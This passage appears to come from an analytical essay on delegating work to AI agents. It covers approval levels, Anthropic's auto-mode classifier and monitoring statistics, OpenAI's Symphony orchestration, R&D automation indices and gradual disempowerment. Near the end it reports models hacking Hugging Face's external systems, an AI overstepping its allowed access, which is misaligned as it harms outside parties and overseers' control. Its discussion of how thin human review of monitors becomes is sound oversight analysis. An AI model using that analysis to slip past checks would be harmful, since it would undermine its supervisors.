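| Approve each action | Answers a prompt before every change | Any single action, if she reads the prompt |
| Approve exceptions | Decides the cases that a rule or classifier holds back | Only those cases |
| Audit afterwards | Examines some of the finished work | Repeats of a fault, and harm that someone can still undo |
| Set goals only | States the aim and judges the overall result | Later work, by changing the aim |

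Claude Code went from the first step to the second within months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the default in March as purposefully conservative, with a prompt before every file change and shell command. Anthropic introduced the classifier as an option that month and made it the default on several plans in August. In October it announced the same default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on those plans.

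Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had already written a rule of their own to let some shell commands run without their approval, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. For these users, the realistic alternative to the classifier was often no check at all, which strengthens the case for the change.

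The steps need not apply equally to all work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a vendor's customer story, describes an engineer named Kai who runs three or four sessions with the classifier on and checks them when he needs to. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to reading each item, because the work touches other teams. One satisfied customer isn't much evidence, but his rule is sensible for an integrator because it directs attention to where one person's work meets another's, which is where parts that are correct on their own are most likely to conflict.

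Anthropic's own research shows how small the human part of an audit can become. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor screened every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examined the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reached a person.

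This may be a good use of their time if the system ranks the worst cases first. The published figures don't show whether it does, because they don't include the number of serious cases among the other 99,950. A person could check by reading a random few hundred of those each week. These 50 cases also concern safety, so they are weak evidence of how carefully researchers read the results of their own agents.

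### Symphony

Some teams at OpenAI have come close to only setting goals. *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes how one team built an internal tool by having Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write every line. Each engineer opened a few sessions, assigned tasks, reviewed the results and corrected the agents. Most people could comfortably manage three to five sessions. Beyond that, they forgot which session was doing what, and productivity fell. The team concluded that the limit was human attention.

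As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The OpenAI team's solution was Symphony, a program that connects agents to an ordinary task board. Every open task gets an agent and a separate workspace, and Symphony restarts agents that crash or stall. For a large job, an engineer can ask an agent to study the code and write a plan. Once the engineer is satisfied, the agent divides the plan into tasks and records their dependencies. Other agents start each task when nothing is blocking it. Agents can also propose new tasks, which people assess and schedule. Near the end, the system resolves conflicts between changes and retries failed checks.

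This is close to a planner connected to an executor, with a person between them. Symphony divides the work and does much of the fitting, which are the two tasks at the clinic that in principle don't need a person. At OpenAI, at least, people still approve the plan and review the results. But the published specification doesn't require any particular form of approval, so another company could run Symphony without any.

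On some teams, the number of merged pull requests rose sixfold in the first three weeks. The post gives no figures for faults, so the increase could have come partly from weaker review. Whether review had to weaken depends on how much time it took before. An engineer who used to spend 15% of her time on review and the rest on steering agents could review six times as much, just as carefully, in 90% of her time. If review used to take half her time, she would have to check each change in a third of the time or less. Anyone who copies Symphony would need to know which case applies before treating a sixfold increase as an improvement.

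Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that they could no longer correct an agent midway, and that some results missed the aim completely. They responded by improving the tests, tools and documentation instead of repairing the results by hand. This approach works well for faults that someone notices. They also kept ambiguous problems and tasks that need strong judgment in interactive sessions with an engineer.

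Another of their lessons supports Ngo. Early versions gave each agent a narrow step, such as changing the code, and handled everything around it with fixed rules. The team found this too restrictive for the newer models, so it gave agents more tools and set them objectives, as a good manager would with a member of staff. This removed some of the boundaries that had made each piece of work easy to inspect but limited the system's usefulness.

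### How much AI leads already

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an attempt to measure how far AI has taken over the company's AI research and development. Its scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no person involved. At level 4 AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where level 3 means AI does large pieces under close direction, and no measured area was fully autonomous.

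The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Business Today notes that no standard method exists for measuring it and that AI helps to rate the work of AI. An outside review by METR (2026) also criticized Anthropic's earlier assessment of its automation, in the research section of its February risk report. METR judged that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion, partly because a staff survey on model use had a small sample and questions that were too coarse.

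The index also depends on what counts as supervision, because level 4 differs from level 5 only in having a person supervise the work. If that person approves everything without reading it, work classified as level 4 is effectively at level 5. Measuring the person's catch rate would show whether this is happening, but the reported figures don't include it.

People still seem to contribute a lot to longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some of those tasks might have succeeded without the intervention, and an AI classifier judged the outcomes. But OpenAI concludes that agents need significant steering, even though it has an incentive to find the opposite. It adds that people still set research priorities and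 decide which results to pursue. Planning at that level makes up very little of what its agents write, but plans are short, so their share of the text is a poor measure of their importance.

In an earlier survey, most Anthropic employees said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude. They also reported that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't otherwise have been done. The saving *S* in the break-even rule can therefore be smaller than it looks, because an employee who gets a dashboard that wouldn't otherwise have been built hasn't saved the hours it would have taken to build by hand.

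Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they fit the pattern in the company figures, in which execution has advanced further than judgment about what a good result would be.

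Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its model training in the summer of 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of the company Hugging Face.

For the clinic, this evidence favors letting the ninth service divide the work and run routine combination tests soon, provided it does well on the same seeded errors and conflicts the manager was given. The evidence gives much less support for letting it resolve conflicts between aims. The break-even rule can't settle those conflicts, because someone has to decide what counts as a loss before anyone can calculate *L*.

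### From one clinic to whole institutions

The combined effect of many handovers could be bad even if each one passes the break-even test. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. These institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. As AI takes over those contributions, institutions have less need to respond to what people want, and those that still respond when it puts them at a disadvantage may lose out to those that don't. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people's position in another, for instance when companies that need few employees use their wealth to influence the law.

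The clinic's manager has this kind of influence on a small scale. The director needs her to get a release out, so he has to listen when she objects to a new use of patients' data. She can refuse, resign or tell a regulator. If a ninth service replaced her, the clinic would lose this restraint on the director, even if the service caught every technical fault she catches. The break-even rule doesn't count this restraint because it isn't tied to any particular output.

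One reply is that influence doesn't depend only on being needed for work. Pensioners have considerable political power in many countries because they vote, and shareholders control companies they don't work for. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing over work isn't permanent disempowerment if people can still take it back. People with good AI advisers might defend their interests better than they do now. Drexler expects those at the top to keep their authority.

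The reply shows that the outcome isn't inevitable, but it assumes that votes, shares and legal rights will keep their force when the people who hold them contribute little else, which Kulveit and colleagues question. Drexler's expectation is also less reassuring than it seems, because a director who keeps his own authority may willingly remove everyone below him who could refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* identifies a plausible mechanism, but it doesn't measure how fast it works or how much delegation would be too much.

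A clinic could at least test whether its decision is still reversible by having staff try, once a year, to plan, combine and release a version without the ninth service. If nobody remembers how, the director still has the right to take the work back but can't do so in practice.
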